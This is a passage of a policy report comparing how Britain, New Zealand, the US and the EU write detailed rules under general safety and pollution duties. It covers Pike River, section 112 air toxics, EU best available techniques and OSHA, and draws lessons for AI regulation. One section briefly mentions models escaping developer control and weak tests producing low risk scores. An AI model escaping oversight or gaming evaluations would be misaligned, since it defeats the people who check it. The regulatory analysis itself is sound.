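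The probability of an accident is easy to forget. HSE's guide for new inspectors, for example, describes spending £1 million to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people as "obviously proportionate". With the checklist's odds and values, preventing 150 deaths is worth about £50,000, and a factor of 10 raises the spending limit to about £500,000, half the cost of the safeguard. Counting deaths alone and applying the same factor, the £1 million would be required only if the chance of an explosion over the plant's life were at least 1 in 2,000. The guide is probably right about most plants that could kill 150 people, but someone still has to estimate the odds, and without an accident record, two honest analysts' estimates could differ by much more than a factor of three.

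The factor of 10 is also a matter of judgement. HSE has no formula for it and knows of no authoritative case that settles how it should rise with the risk. Perhaps for these reasons, HSE limits how companies can use cost-benefit analysis. A company cannot rely on the analysis alone to prove that it has done what is reasonably practicable. It also cannot use the analysis to excuse a breach of a specific statutory duty, or to justify dropping recognised good practice unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective.

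### How a code of practice counts in a prosecution

Inspectors usually do not need such calculations. In most cases, HSE compares an employer's precautions with relevant good practice, meaning standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law. Section 17 of the 1974 Act gives approved codes of practice a special status among these standards.

Departing from an approved code is not an offence in itself. But if the prosecutor proves that an employer did not follow a relevant provision, the court will find the employer in breach unless the employer shows that it complied with the law in some other way. Suppose that, under a code, firms should test the air in a storage tank before anyone goes in, and a worker collapses in a tank that nobody tested. Once the prosecutor proves that the test was missed, the firm might still avoid conviction by showing, for instance, that the worker had breathing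 apparatus with its own air supply.

An employer that follows the code is in a strong position but can still be challenged. HSE says that relying on good practice spares employers from weighing risks and costs themselves but leaves the legal duty in place. A code may cover only some of the risks on a site, and new technology can make a higher standard reasonably practicable. HSE does not assume that a universal practice is a good one, so an industry cannot lower the standard by adopting the same poor practice everywhere. When a few employers take unusual care, the standard rises for everyone else only after HSE has evaluated what they do and recognised it as good practice.

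There may be no relevant good practice for a new technology. The employer must then work from what HSE calls "first principles", comparing the remaining risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it. The duty therefore applies before anyone has written detailed guidance, and an employer that does nothing while waiting for a code may have to defend that choice in court.

### How far deaths have fallen in Britain

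In 1974, 651 employees died in accidents at work, according to HSE's *Health and Safety Executive turns 50* (2025). HSE (2026) counted 126 deaths among workers in the year to March 2026, provisionally the lowest annual figure outside the pandemic years. Official counts before 1981 left out the self-employed, who made up about a third of the workers who died in the latest year, so deaths among employees have fallen further than the totals suggest.

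Death rates are a better guide than death counts because the number of people in work has grown. The University of Portsmouth's *The UK's Health and Safety at Work Act is 50* puts the rate in 1974 at 2.9 deaths per 100,000 workers, and HSE's latest figure is 0.37. Spence calculated a fall of 88% between 1974 and 2019/20, using three-year averages at each end to limit the effect of any unusual year. The decline has slowed since about 2010.

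These figures exclude deaths from occupational disease. HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) estimates that past exposure at work, mainly to chemicals and dust, causes around 13,000 deaths a year from lung disease and cancer, about a hundred times the number who die in work accidents.

Some of the fall in accidents would have happened under any law, because Britain closed most of its mines and many of its factories. In the late 1960s about 150 workers a year died in mining and quarrying alone, roughly as many as died in all British industries in the late 2010s. The best estimate of this effect comes from research on non-fatal injuries by the Warwick Institute for Employment Research for HSE. Between 1986 and 2003 the injury rate fell by about a third, and the move into safer occupations would by itself have produced a fall of about 20%. Spence attributes some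 60% of the improvement to the changing mix of jobs. He gives no equivalent share for deaths, and there is no good reason to assume it would be the same.

Spence also compared the death rate with what it might have been without the Act. Deaths had been falling by 3.5% a year in the 1960s, and the rate fell by 4.8% a year after 1974. If the earlier trend had continued for 45 years, the rate would have dropped by about 80% instead of 88%, leaving it roughly two-thirds higher than it was in 2019/20. That would be a large benefit, but the estimate depends on projecting nine years of poor data across almost half a century.

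Britain's record looks less impressive beside those of other countries. Over similar periods, the rate fell by 4.4% a year in France, 4.5% in Spain and 4.7% in Poland, and Spence assumed that none of them had a regime like Britain's. Britain's rate was still low in 2018, when the UK had 0.61 deaths per 100,000 employees, compared with an EU average of 1.17, after adjustment for each country's mix of industries.

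Spence concluded that the Robens system deserves part of the credit for safer workplaces, especially for the fall in non-fatal injuries, which had been rising before the reform. This seems fair. The TUC, the British trade union federation, estimates that there have been at least 14,000 fewer deaths since the Act became law, but thinks the decline of heavy industry accounts for some of that reduction.

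Annual death rates are of little use for judging how well a law prevents disasters, which are too rare to show up as a trend. The explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 happened under the 1974 Act. Spence suggests assessing the control of major hazards by counting warning signs, such as gas leaks on oil platforms. New Zealand's officials relied mainly on injury rates.

### New Zealand repeals its mining rules

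Until 1992 New Zealand regulated coal mines in detail. The Pike River Royal Commission's *Collaboration between government agencies* describes how the Coal Mines Act 1979 worked. A company needed a licence to mine. Mines inspectors reviewed its application, and the licence set conditions on safety and on how much coal the company could extract. Regulations set standards for ventilation, explosives and managers' qualifications.

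The Health and Safety in Employment Act 1992 replaced this with a general duty on employers to "take all practicable steps" to keep workers safe. Each mining company had to decide for itself how to manage its hazards. The reform was part of a wider programme of deregulation and included most of the legislative changes Robens had recommended 20 years earlier.

Britain's 1974 Act kept the older safety statutes in force until new regulations and codes could gradually replace them, so British mine owners still had detailed rules to follow. New Zealand instead repealed its mining rules when its new Act came into force. The Pike River Royal Commission's *Proposals for reform* concludes that this left mine operators and inspectors "in limbo".

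New mining regulations followed after some years, and in 1999 they included detailed requirements for common hazards such as methane. Approved codes of practice for mining never appeared. MinEx, the industry's safety council, wrote some guidance, but the Department of Labour, which enforced the Act, did not endorse it. The department's papers suggest that the regulations were delayed partly because some people believed the Act was working well enough without them.

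Detailed rules for underground coal mining would have cost New Zealand far less to write than rules for a new technology. Methane was an old hazard, and the government had just repealed rules that drew on long experience of mining accidents. Queensland and New South Wales, Australia's main mining states, also had up-to-date regulations and codes that New Zealand could have adapted, as the Pike River Royal Commission later recommended. This lower cost weakens the argument, based on Kaplow's reasoning about the cost of rules, that the industry had too few firms to justify a rulebook. New Zealand had only about five underground coal mines in 2012, and two of those had suspended production.

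### Two inspectors for the whole industry

New Zealand also rejected Robens's advice on the regulator. It put the Act under the Department of Labour, which had many other responsibilities. By 2010 the department had two mining inspectors, who had to cover underground coal mines, other mines and quarries.

Both inspectors held first-class mine managers' certificates, so they knew the industry. They mainly inspected mines in person. The department had not trained them to audit a company's safety systems or analyse trends in its data, and it gave them no specialist help with electrical or mechanical equipment. In line with departmental policy, they preferred negotiating agreements with companies to using their enforcement powers. In February 2010 an internal steering group warned senior managers that the inspectorate lacked capacity and that another mining disaster was possible. The group asked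 for a third inspector but did not get one.

Mining was an extreme case of a wider shortage of inspectors. New Zealand had 0.8 general safety inspectors for every 10,000 employees in 2009/10. Western Australia, which had the lowest rate of any Australian jurisdiction, had almost 20% more per employee. The department spent about 19 Australian dollars per employee on workplace safety, compared with an Australian average of 30. It did not suggest in its annual reports to Parliament that it was concerned about whether it could do the job.

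The Pike River Royal Commission thought the department had misunderstood the Act. The Act put the main responsibility for safety on employers, and the department took this to mean that it had less to do. But the Act also required the department to guide employers and take all reasonable steps to make sure they complied.

The approval process offered no protection either. Under the 1979 Act, one agency had overseen both licensing and safety. After the reforms, the body that granted mining permits did not consider safety, the conservation department looked mainly at effects above ground, and local councils concentrated on the environment. The Department of Labour did not have to approve a mine before work began. The Pike River Royal Commission objected that the agencies hardly communicated with one another about safety, but it found no fundamental flaw in dividing these jobs, which New South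 Wales, Queensland and Alberta also divide.

### The explosion and the company's failures

Pike River Coal was a new company with no experience of underground coal mining. On 19 November 2010, methane exploded in its mine on the west coast of the South Island. Two men escaped and 29 died.

The state of the law does not excuse the company's dangerous decisions, because a mining company does not need a code of practice to know that explosive gas is dangerous. The company was behind schedule and short of money, and it began cutting coal with high-pressure water jets before the mine was ready. It placed the main ventilation fan underground, where the explosion disabled it. In the 48 days before the disaster, staff reported methane at explosive levels 21 times and at lower but potentially dangerous levels 27 times.

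Courts did enforce the duty to take all practicable steps. In 2013 a judge convicted Pike River Coal, by then in receivership, on nine charges, fined it NZ$760,000 and ordered it to pay NZ$3.41 million in reparation. Prosecutors dropped the charges against its former chief executive, Peter Whittall, in an arrangement that included a payment to the families and survivors. The Supreme Court ruled the arrangement unlawful in 2017. As with the FSA's fine on Citigroup, effective enforcement came only after the harm had occurred.

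### What the Royal Commission said about the law

The commission judged the 1992 Act "generally fit for purpose" and did not condemn its general duty. It thought New Zealand had gone wrong mainly in implementing and administering the Act. The move towards self-management by employers had been appropriate, it said, but the regulations and codes that should have supported it were missing. The commission wanted early changes to the Act to give workers a stronger say in safety, including trained representatives who could stop work in immediate danger, and to give company directors safety duties of their own.

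The Pike River Royal Commission was much more critical of the mining regulations, which often required an employer to "take all practicable steps" to meet a specific requirement. It said that the phrase made sense in the Act but "makes no sense when applied to the mandatory requirements of the regulations", and gave the example of the requirement for a second way out of a mine.

At Pike River the supposed second way out was a ladder up a ventilation shaft, a climb of more than 100 metres through air that could fill with smoke or gas in an emergency. Without the qualifying phrase, an inspector would ask whether the mine had a usable second exit, and the answer would be no. With it, the company could argue that a proper exit was not yet practicable, and the inspector would have to discuss construction schedules and costs. By adding the phrase, the drafters turned a rule back into an open-ended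 duty. British law would have had a similar problem if Parliament had attached "so far as is reasonably practicable" to a requirement to have a fire exit.

The commission also found gaps in the regulations. No rule required a mine to have a ventilation officer or prohibited putting the main fan underground. Employers had to identify and manage serious hazards, which implied that they needed a proper management system, but the regulations did not explicitly require one. The commission wanted each company to write plans for its main hazards and the inspectorate to assess those plans before mining began.

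Approved codes may not have saved the 29 men. The company had ignored warnings about methane, which detailed regulations already covered, so it might well have ignored a code too. The two overstretched inspectors could not have checked compliance with a long code any more thoroughly than they checked compliance with the regulations. But a code would have given them an official minimum to compare with the mine's ventilation and escape plans, and the company would have had to explain any shortfall. The strongest case is for having both detailed codes and enough inspectors to check them, which is close to what the commission recommended.

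It also proposed that the regulator fill the gap on critical matters by issuing approved codes as an interim measure, since changing an act or regulations takes time. Employers and inspectors could work from these codes while lawyers drafted the legal changes.

### The reforms of 2013 and 2015

The government went further than the commission had asked. In 2013 it set up WorkSafe New Zealand, a regulator solely for workplace safety, and issued new mining regulations that require plans for managing a mine's principal hazards. WorkSafe then began issuing approved codes for mining. Parliament replaced the 1992 Act with the Health and Safety at Work Act 2015, which took effect in April 2016 and drew heavily on Australian law.

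The 2015 Act replaced "all practicable steps" with "so far as is reasonably practicable". A company must first consider how likely the harm is, how severe it could be, what people know about the hazard and which safeguards are available. Only then may it consider cost, including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. New Zealand thus put the idea behind the 1949 British judgment into statute. The Act also gave directors and senior managers a personal duty to make sure their company complies.

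| Question | Britain from 1974 | New Zealand mining, 1992–2010 | New Zealand mining after the reforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detail? | Ministers make regulations; the safety regulator issues codes | Ministers made regulations; nobody issued approved codes | Ministers make regulations; WorkSafe develops codes |
| By when? | No general deadline | No deadline | No general deadline, but mining regulations came before the new Act |
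| What applies in the meantime? | Older statutes, until new rules replace them, and the general duty | The general duty, after the repeal of the old rules | The general duty and existing regulations |
| What force does a code have? | An employer that departs from it must show it complied another way | No approved code existed | A court may use it as evidence of what the duty required |
| Who checks? | HSE and local authorities | Two inspectors in a large department | Specialist inspectors at WorkSafe |

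It is hard to say how much safer these reforms have made work in New Zealand. The country has not had another mining disaster like Pike River, but several large underground coal mines have closed, so there are fewer places where one could happen. Its overall rate of work deaths has remained well above Britain's and Australia's.

The new system also failed to prevent another disaster. In December 2019 the volcano on Whakaari, or White Island, erupted while 47 tourists and guides were there, and 22 of them died. WorkSafe prosecuted tour operators and others under the 2015 Act, and an independent review found shortcomings in WorkSafe's own oversight. In 2025, more than five years after the eruption, the High Court overturned the conviction of the company that owned the island. It ruled that the part of the duty at issue did not apply to the company, because it had granted access to tour operators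 without controlling what they did there.

The New Zealand government elected in 2023 has responded to the complaint that the law is unclear by proposing to narrow it. Under plans announced in 2025, small businesses in low-risk work would have to manage only "critical" risks, those that could cause death or serious harm. Following an approved code would be enough to meet an employer's duty, and industry groups could draft codes for a minister to approve. The details may have changed since.

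The proposal on codes would give New Zealand employers more certainty than British ones have, and might encourage industries to write codes that the government has been slow to produce. It would also make flaws in a code more serious. A British court can still find that an employer should have done more than the code says, for example because the code is out of date. Under the proposal, following the code would be enough to comply, so workers would have to rely on the regulator to notice and correct such flaws. Pike River's miners worked under a regulator that had issued no mining codes in 18 years.

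## Industrial pollution in the United States and Europe

In 1970 Congress ordered limits on toxic air pollution, but by 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had written them for only seven pollutants. Americans living near chemical plants waited even longer for these limits than New Zealand's miners did for a code of practice. In the European Union, officials produced long technical documents on how to run a clean factory, but the authorities that issued factory permits could depart from them. Congress and the EU's legislators eventually rewrote their laws.

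### Seven pollutants in twenty years

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act of 1970 dealt with hazardous air pollutants, meaning those likely to cause deaths or serious illness. EPA had to list the ones it intended to regulate. It then had 180 days to propose limits for a listed pollutant and another 180 days to make them final. The limits had to protect public health with an "ample margin of safety", which the Act did not define.

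Garrett and Winner report in *Regulation of Hazardous Emissions* (1992) that by 1990 EPA had listed eight pollutants and regulated some sources of seven. They attribute the delay partly to a common assumption that toxic emissions mostly harmed workers, whom workplace safety law already protected. That view became harder to hold in 1989, when the government first published companies' figures for their toxic releases. EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* puts the total released into the air at more than 2.7 billion pounds a year, or about 1.2 million tonnes.

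The other reason was a dispute over what an ample margin of safety meant for substances that cause cancer. Scientists could not identify a risk-free dose of these substances, so the Act, read literally, seemed to require zero emissions, which would have closed whole industries. The 180-day deadlines started only when EPA listed a pollutant, so the agency could avoid both the deadlines and the dilemma by not listing it.

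EPA did put vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics, on the list. *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (Bork, 1987), the appeal court ruling that tried to settle the dispute, recounts the history of its regulation. EPA estimated that uncontrolled plants caused up to 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living around them. In 1976 it set limits based on the best available control technology, which it expected to cut emissions by 95%. That would leave about one cancer a year at most. EPA did not say whether this remaining risk was acceptable, or how it related to an ample margin of safety.

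EPA defended its approach by arguing that the cost of closing an industry would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit of removing the remaining risk. This is close to the British test of what is reasonably practicable, which Congress had not enacted.

An environmental group sued, and in 1977 EPA settled by proposing to halve one of the main limits and adopt zero emissions as a long-term goal. EPA then took no final action for more than seven years and withdrew the proposal in 1985, partly because of the cost. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), another environmental group, challenged the withdrawal. It argued that EPA had to set a limit of zero for any pollutant with no known safe level, while EPA argued that it could base the limit on the best available technology.

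Garrett and Winner explain that in July 1987 the court rejected both readings and told EPA to decide in two steps. EPA first had to find the minimum control needed to protect health, without considering cost or feasibility. It could then weigh cost and feasibility in deciding how much further to go to provide an ample margin of safety.

The ruling still did not define how much risk was compatible with protecting health. In its 1989 limits for benzene, EPA adopted a presumption that the person most exposed to a plant's emissions should face a lifetime cancer risk of no more than about 1 in 10,000. Its models typically assumed that this person stayed beside the plant 24 hours a day for 70 years. EPA had taken 19 years to attach even a presumptive number to the phrase "ample margin of safety".

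### A limit based on the best plants

In 1990 Congress took over the listing of pollutants, which EPA had been able to avoid, and wrote 189 substances and groups of substances into the Act. Anyone can petition EPA to change the list. The agency has 18 months to answer and may not refuse solely because it lacks the staff or time to review the request. Additions have still been rare. EPA made its first, the solvent 1-bromopropane, in 2022.

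EPA had to sort the plants that emit these substances into categories and set limits for each. The main targets were plants that could emit at least 10 tons of one listed substance, or 25 tons of several combined, in a year. Under the current text of section 112 in the U.S. Code, the limits must require the greatest reduction that EPA finds achievable after considering cost.

The statute also sets a minimum standard, called the floor. A new plant must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant. In a category with 30 or more plants, the limit for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12%. In smaller categories, EPA uses the average of the best five.

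Suppose a category has 50 plants, so the cleanest 12 percent are six plants. If those six emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 grams of a solvent per tonne of product (invented figures), their average is 4 grams. EPA could then set the limit for existing plants at 4 grams per tonne or lower.

| Plant | Emissions now (grams per tonne) | Cut needed to reach 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanest | 2 | None |
| Sixth cleanest | 7 | 43% |
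| Typical | 20 | 80% |
| Dirtiest | 50 | 92% |

Even two of the six best plants would have to improve. A new plant would have to match the cleanest one, at 2 grams. Actual limits are usually looser than a simple average because EPA allows for normal variation in a plant's emissions.

The calculation does not require estimating the probability of cancer or putting a price on a life. It also reduces the advantage that firms gain from knowing more than EPA. A company that tells EPA that 4 grams is impossible has to explain how its competitors manage it. EPA considers cost only when deciding whether to set a limit below 4 grams. EPA points out that the limit does not prescribe particular equipment, so each plant can look for the cheapest way to meet it.

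Basing the floor on the best 12% of plants works badly in an industry where every plant controls pollution poorly, because the best 12% will too. Britain's safety regulator can refuse to recognise a practice as good practice even if it is universal. EPA can similarly set a limit stricter than the floor, but it then has to defend the extra cost. It must also review its limits at least every eight years to take account of new techniques.

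### What happens when EPA is late

Congress required EPA to regulate at least 40 categories by November 1992, a quarter of all categories by 1994, half by 1997 and the rest by 2000. Existing plants would then have up to three years to comply, with a possible extra year to install equipment.

Citizens can sue EPA for missing a deadline, but a lawsuit usually produces only another deadline. The Act therefore has a fallback rule. Eighteen months after EPA misses the deadline for a category's standard, every large plant in that category must apply for a permit. The permitting authority, normally a state agency, must then set limits for each plant equivalent to those EPA would have set if it had met the deadline. For a standard due in November 2000, companies had to apply by May 2002. If EPA issues its standard after a plant has its permit, the authority must revise the permit at the next renewal,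 and the plant may get up to eight years to comply.

This gives industry a reason to want the national standard. Without it, a company with plants in ten states might face ten different limits and pay for ten sets of negotiations, and the states would have to do EPA's work. If Congress had suspended the duty until EPA was ready, as the EU did with its high-risk AI duties when the standards were late, companies would have gained from every month of delay.

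Congress wrote an even firmer fallback for coke ovens, which bake coal into fuel for making steel. If EPA failed to issue one set of limits in time, numbers already in the Act would apply automatically. For example, no more than 3% of oven doors could leak, or 5% on the tallest ovens.

Wichers, Cooke and colleagues (1992), lawyers writing two years after the reform, thought the new programme might prove no more effective than the old one. Their doubts were partly justified, since EPA went on to miss many of its deadlines. But the reform did succeed in getting the standards issued. EPA had completed the first round, covering 174 categories of plant, by about 2004, and it finished most of the late standards before states had to write many limits of their own.

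The requirement for an ample margin of safety survived as a second stage. Within eight years of setting a technology-based limit, EPA must examine the remaining risk. If the most exposed person still faces a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million or more from a pollutant, EPA must issue further standards. These need not bring the risk below that level, and Congress left EPA's 1989 interpretation in place. The fallback rule covers only the first stage. EPA has often been late with the second, and environmental groups have had to sue for new deadlines.

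### Mercury from power plants

EPA estimates that American emissions of toxic air pollutants fell by 74% between 1990 and 2017. Section 112 can account for only part of that fall, because the total includes emissions from cars and lorries, which other rules cover.

Coal-fired power plants are a clearer example. Congress left them out of the 1990 timetable and told EPA to study them first. They had no federal mercury limit until 2012, eight years after EPA had finished setting standards for most other industries. Earthjustice's *EPA Dismantles Protections for Mercury and Air Toxics From Power Plants* says the 2012 standards led to a 90% cut in mercury and an 80% cut in other toxic metals. Earthjustice represents groups suing the government over these rules, and its account leaves out the decline of coal. American coal-fired generation roughly halved in the 2010s, which would have halved mercury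 emissions even without new controls. For emissions to fall by 90%, plants also had to cut the mercury released per unit of electricity by about 80%.

### The exemptions of 2025 and 2026

Section 112 allows the president to exempt a plant for up to two years, and to renew the exemption, if he determines that the technology to meet a standard "is not available" and that the exemption is in the interests of national security. No president had used this power before 2025.

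In March of that year, EPA invited companies to email requests for exemptions from nine recently tightened rules. Olalde (2026) obtained 3,000 pages of the correspondence for *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules*. EPA told him that its air quality experts had played no meaningful role in deciding whether a plant should be exempt.

The first proclamation concerned a 2024 rule that tightened the mercury standards from July 2027. In *Regulatory Relief for Certain Stationary Sources to Promote American Energy*, Trump (2025) excused the listed coal plants from the tighter standards until July 2029 but kept them under the older limits. He determined that the technology needed to comply by 2027 did not exist "in a commercially viable form", and that closing plants would endanger the electricity supply. Later proclamations used similar wording. In *Regulatory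 Relief for Certain Stationary Sources to Promote American Coke Oven Processing*, Trump argued that the coke oven rule would harm an industry that defence and infrastructure depend on for steel.

By the end of 2025 the exemptions covered a third of coal-fired power plants, a quarter of chemical manufacturers, nearly half of commercial sterilisation plants and every coke oven, according to NRDC's *A Free Pass to Polluters*. KBIA's *Communities worry for their health after Trump weakens pollution limits* (2026) reports that 200 plants were exempt by October 2026.

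The companies object mainly to the deadlines and the cost. Ameren Missouri, which owns one of the country's largest sources of mercury, said it would struggle to design, buy and install new controls by 2027 and would have to shut down generating units to fit them. Two trade groups estimated that compliance would cost chemical manufacturers tens of billions of dollars and said some of the technology did not exist.

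Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (2026), by an NRDC lawyer who is suing over the exemptions, points to evidence that the technology needed to meet the standards did exist. Some exempt power plants and sterilisers had already reported emissions low enough to comply. Many of the requirements for chemical plants and coke ovens are for routine work such as checking for leaks. EPA concluded in October 2025 that coke ovens would face no significant immediate difficulty in meeting their standards, six weeks before the president determined that the technology was not available.

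That evidence is hard to reconcile with exempting whole industries, though it does not rule out problems at particular plants. The 1990 reform removed open-ended wording from the main duty but left an equally open-ended phrase in the exemption clause. The Act does not specify how expensive or slow a technology has to be before it counts as unavailable, and it does not require the president to publish any evidence.

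Opponents have filed five lawsuits, and the government argues that courts cannot review the president's determinations. In its *Defendants' Reply Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice asks the court to dismiss the chemical plant case or decide it for the government. A second suit, over the coal plants, was still open in July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*.

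In February 2026, EPA made the change permanent for coal plants by repealing the 2024 mercury rule, including its requirement for equipment that measures pollution continuously. The 2012 standards remain in effect.

NRDC blames the exemptions for a surge in coal plant pollution in 2025. That seems doubtful, because the stricter mercury limits were not due to take effect until July 2027. The exemptions may have led plants to postpone upgrades, but they did not change what a plant could lawfully emit in 2025.

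### Best available techniques in Europe

The EU's 1996 directive on integrated pollution prevention and control required large industrial plants to have a permit with limits based on the "best available techniques". Techniques include a plant's equipment and the way operators run and maintain the plant. A technique is available if the industry can use it under economically and technically viable conditions, considering costs and benefits. The best techniques are those that most effectively protect the environment as a whole, so a filter that removes pollutants from the air but releases them into a river would not qualify.

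The directive also required the Commission to organise an exchange of information on these techniques. A Commission office in Seville runs it. For each industry, the office convenes a working group of national officials, companies and environmental organisations. The group decides which pollutants matter and sends questionnaires to plants, asking what they emit and what equipment they use. The office compares the answers and drafts a reference document, which the group revises. The final text describes the best techniques and the range of emissions that plants using them achieve.

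Under the 1996 directive, permitting authorities only had to take these documents into account, and could also allow for a plant's technical characteristics, its location and local environmental conditions. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reference document gave a range of 10 to 20 milligrams of dust per cubic metre for cement kilns. One authority might set a limit of 15, while another allowed 50 because its kiln was old and the town needed the jobs. Both could say they had considered the document.

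When the Commission prepared its 2007 reform proposal, it found that many permits set limits outside the documents' ranges with little justification. Some governments had not even issued the permits. The deadline for existing plants was October 2007, and in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice fined Sweden €2 million because it still had not issued all of them.

### The directive of 2010 and its revision

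The Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 kept the exchange of information but gave its results more legal force. National representatives now vote on the conclusions, which are the central part of each reference document, and the Commission publishes them as a legal decision. Authorities must set limits that keep a plant's emissions within the published range during normal operation. They have four years from publication to update permits and ensure that existing plants comply.

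The 2017 conclusions give a range from below 1 to 7 micrograms per cubic metre for mercury emissions from large existing power plants that burn lignite, a soft brown coal. An authority may set a limit as high as 7, but normally no higher.

The authority can grant a derogation, or permission to exceed the range, if the plant's location, local conditions or technical characteristics would make the cost of compliance disproportionate to the environmental benefit. A company's weak finances do not qualify as a reason. The authority must publish its reasons, and for plants such as power stations and waste incinerators it may not allow emissions above the maximum limits in the directive's annexes. The directive left national officials to decide what counts as disproportionate, much as the London Protocol leaves that decision to the authority that licenses a port's dredging.

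The directive required authorities to use the older reference documents until new conclusions appeared, though the emission ranges in them were not yet binding. If no conclusions covered an activity, the authority had to determine the best available techniques itself, after consulting the operator. As under the American fallback, a plant still had to have limits even when there was no central document.

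Although the ranges were binding, the Commission found before proposing a revision in 2022 that most authorities set limits at the lenient end. The revised directive, adopted in 2024, requires authorities to set the strictest limit that the particular plant can achieve. The operator has to assess whether the plant could meet the strict end of the range. At the lignite plant, an official who wanted to set a limit of 7 would need an explanation of why the plant could not achieve 3.

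The revision added a common method for judging disproportionate costs and extended the law to metal mines, large battery factories and more livestock farms. The maximum fine for the most serious breaches by companies must be at least 3% of annual EU turnover, and people whose health is harmed by a breach can claim compensation. In a supply crisis, an authority may relax limits for three months and extend this once for another three, which is much shorter than the two years available to an American president.

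Governments had until July 2026 to put the revision into national law, and the strictest-limit rule will apply to existing plants gradually as new conclusions appear. In December 2025 the Commission proposed dropping some of the revision's planning requirements, so parts of it may change before they have much effect.

| Question | US, 1970–1990 | US since 1990 | EU directive of 1996 | EU directive of 2010 |
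|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detail? | EPA | Congress lists pollutants; EPA sets limits | Permitting authorities, with reference documents as guidance | Commission and governments set ranges; authorities set limits within them |
| By when? | A year after EPA lists a pollutant | Fixed dates up to 2000 | Existing plants' permits by 2007; no date for documents | No binding date for documents; permits updated within four years |
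| What applies in the meantime? | No limit under section 112 | Plant-by-plant limits, starting with applications 18 months after a missed date | The authority's own judgement | Older documents, or the authority's own judgement |
| What force does the detail have? | Binding | Binding, with presidential exemptions | Authorities must consider it | Binding, with derogations |
| Who checks? | EPA and states | EPA and states; citizens can sue | National and local inspectors | National and local inspectors; the Commission can sue governments |

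### European emissions and the time it takes to write a document

The Commission says that emissions of many air pollutants from the plants it regulates fell by 40% to 75% over about 15 years. The European Environment Agency reports that sulphur dioxide emissions from large combustion plants, mostly power stations, fell by 77% between 2004 and 2015, and dust emissions by 81%.

These reductions are impressive, but binding ranges may not have caused them. The Commission first published binding ranges for power stations in August 2017, and existing plants had until August 2021 to comply. A separate directive had already imposed numerical limits on power stations, and some stations burned less coal. The figures are better evidence for numerical limits in general than for the European way of writing them.

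The process is also slow. The working group on combustion plants first met in October 2011, and its conclusions took almost six years to produce and almost ten to become binding on existing plants. In 2021 an EU court annulled the conclusions because governments had voted under the wrong majority rule, but it kept them in force while the Commission adopted them again. The documents on waste treatment (2013 to 2018) and on food and drink (2014 to 2019) each took about five years. Much of that time goes into gathering data from plants and negotiating over it, which also makes the ranges credible.

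### Measurement and other limits on the comparison with AI

An instrument in a chimney can measure dust in milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent inspectors should get roughly the same result. The American floor and the European ranges both depend on such repeatable measurements, because officials can average the best six plants or compare a permit with a range only if every plant's performance is measured on the same scale.

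AI regulators have no such scale for the most serious risks. There is no agreed unit for how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon, or for how likely it is to escape its developer's control. A low risk score can also come from a weak test, so a floor based on these scores could reward the developer with the weakest tests.

When pollution cannot practicably be measured, American law allows the EPA to require particular equipment or working practices instead of a numerical limit, but the agency must return to a numerical limit whenever one becomes feasible. AI regulators could likewise require developers to run certain tests or take certain measures to protect their models from theft. An inspector can check whether a developer has done these things, but it is harder to establish whether they have reduced the risk than whether a filter has reduced dust.

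There are also few frontier developers. If the category had five companies, the best five would be the whole industry, and the floor would be no stricter than average practice. The rule for new plants, which must match the best performer, would be stricter, but it would give the leading company a reason to keep its safety measures modest or secret, since they would become the minimum for every later model, including its own.

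European timetables are too slow for AI. If a reference document were begun in 2026 and took five years to write, it would appear in 2031, and existing plants would have until 2035 to comply. Today's frontier models will almost certainly be obsolete by then, although a cement kiln built today will probably still be running.

Much pollution also causes harm through long exposure, which gives inspectors time to find a plant over its limit and make it cut its emissions. Some of the AI accidents that worry regulators could cause irreversible harm in a single event, so mine explosions are a closer comparison for them than factory emissions.

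The fallback rule is easier to borrow, because a legislature can decide what follows a missed deadline without measuring anything. The rule still needs people who can carry it out. When EPA missed its deadline, state agencies could write limits for a chemical plant because they had issued air pollution permits for years and could look at what similar plants achieved. An official asked to write limits for a frontier model would have few other models to compare it with, and might depend on the developer for most of the evidence.

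## American general duties enforced without a detailed standard

A regulator can enforce an open-ended duty against a firm even if nobody has written a technical standard. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, have done so for decades. They have to prove a separate case against each firm, which is slow, and courts have limited what the FTC can order a firm to do.

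### The general duty clause

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 allows the Labor Department, which includes OSHA, to write detailed safety standards. The Act's general duty clause covers hazards that the standards miss. It requires every employer to keep the workplace "free from recognized hazards" likely to kill or seriously harm its employees. A congressional committee explained in 1970 that the clause would protect people whose work was so unusual that no standard yet applied to it.

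Read literally, "free from" would make an employer liable for every serious accident. A court ruled in 1973 that Congress had meant the duty to be achievable, so it covers only hazards that an employer can prevent. OSHA has to prove four things:

1. An activity or condition in the workplace presented a hazard to an employee.
2. The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
3. The hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm, or did cause it.
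4. There was a feasible way to eliminate the hazard or materially reduce it.

Under the American general duty clause, OSHA has to prove that the employer could have done more and that a reasonably prudent employer in the industry would have taken the precaution OSHA proposes. British law instead requires the employer to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

### The death of a trainer at SeaWorld

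On 24 February 2010 Dawn Brancheau, a trainer at SeaWorld's park in Orlando, Florida, was lying on a platform just below the water during a performance with a killer whale called Tilikum. He dragged her into the pool, where she drowned. OSHA accused SeaWorld of wilfully exposing its trainers to the danger of drowning or injury and proposed a fine of $70,000.

OSHA also cited the park for missing railings on two stairways and proposed a $5,000 fine, according to *SeaWorld of Florida LLC*, a decision by an administrative judge at OSHRC, the commission that hears appeals against OSHA. A specific standard required the railings, so an inspector only had to look at the stairs to find the violation. No standard covered work with killer whales, and the judge held a nine-day hearing.

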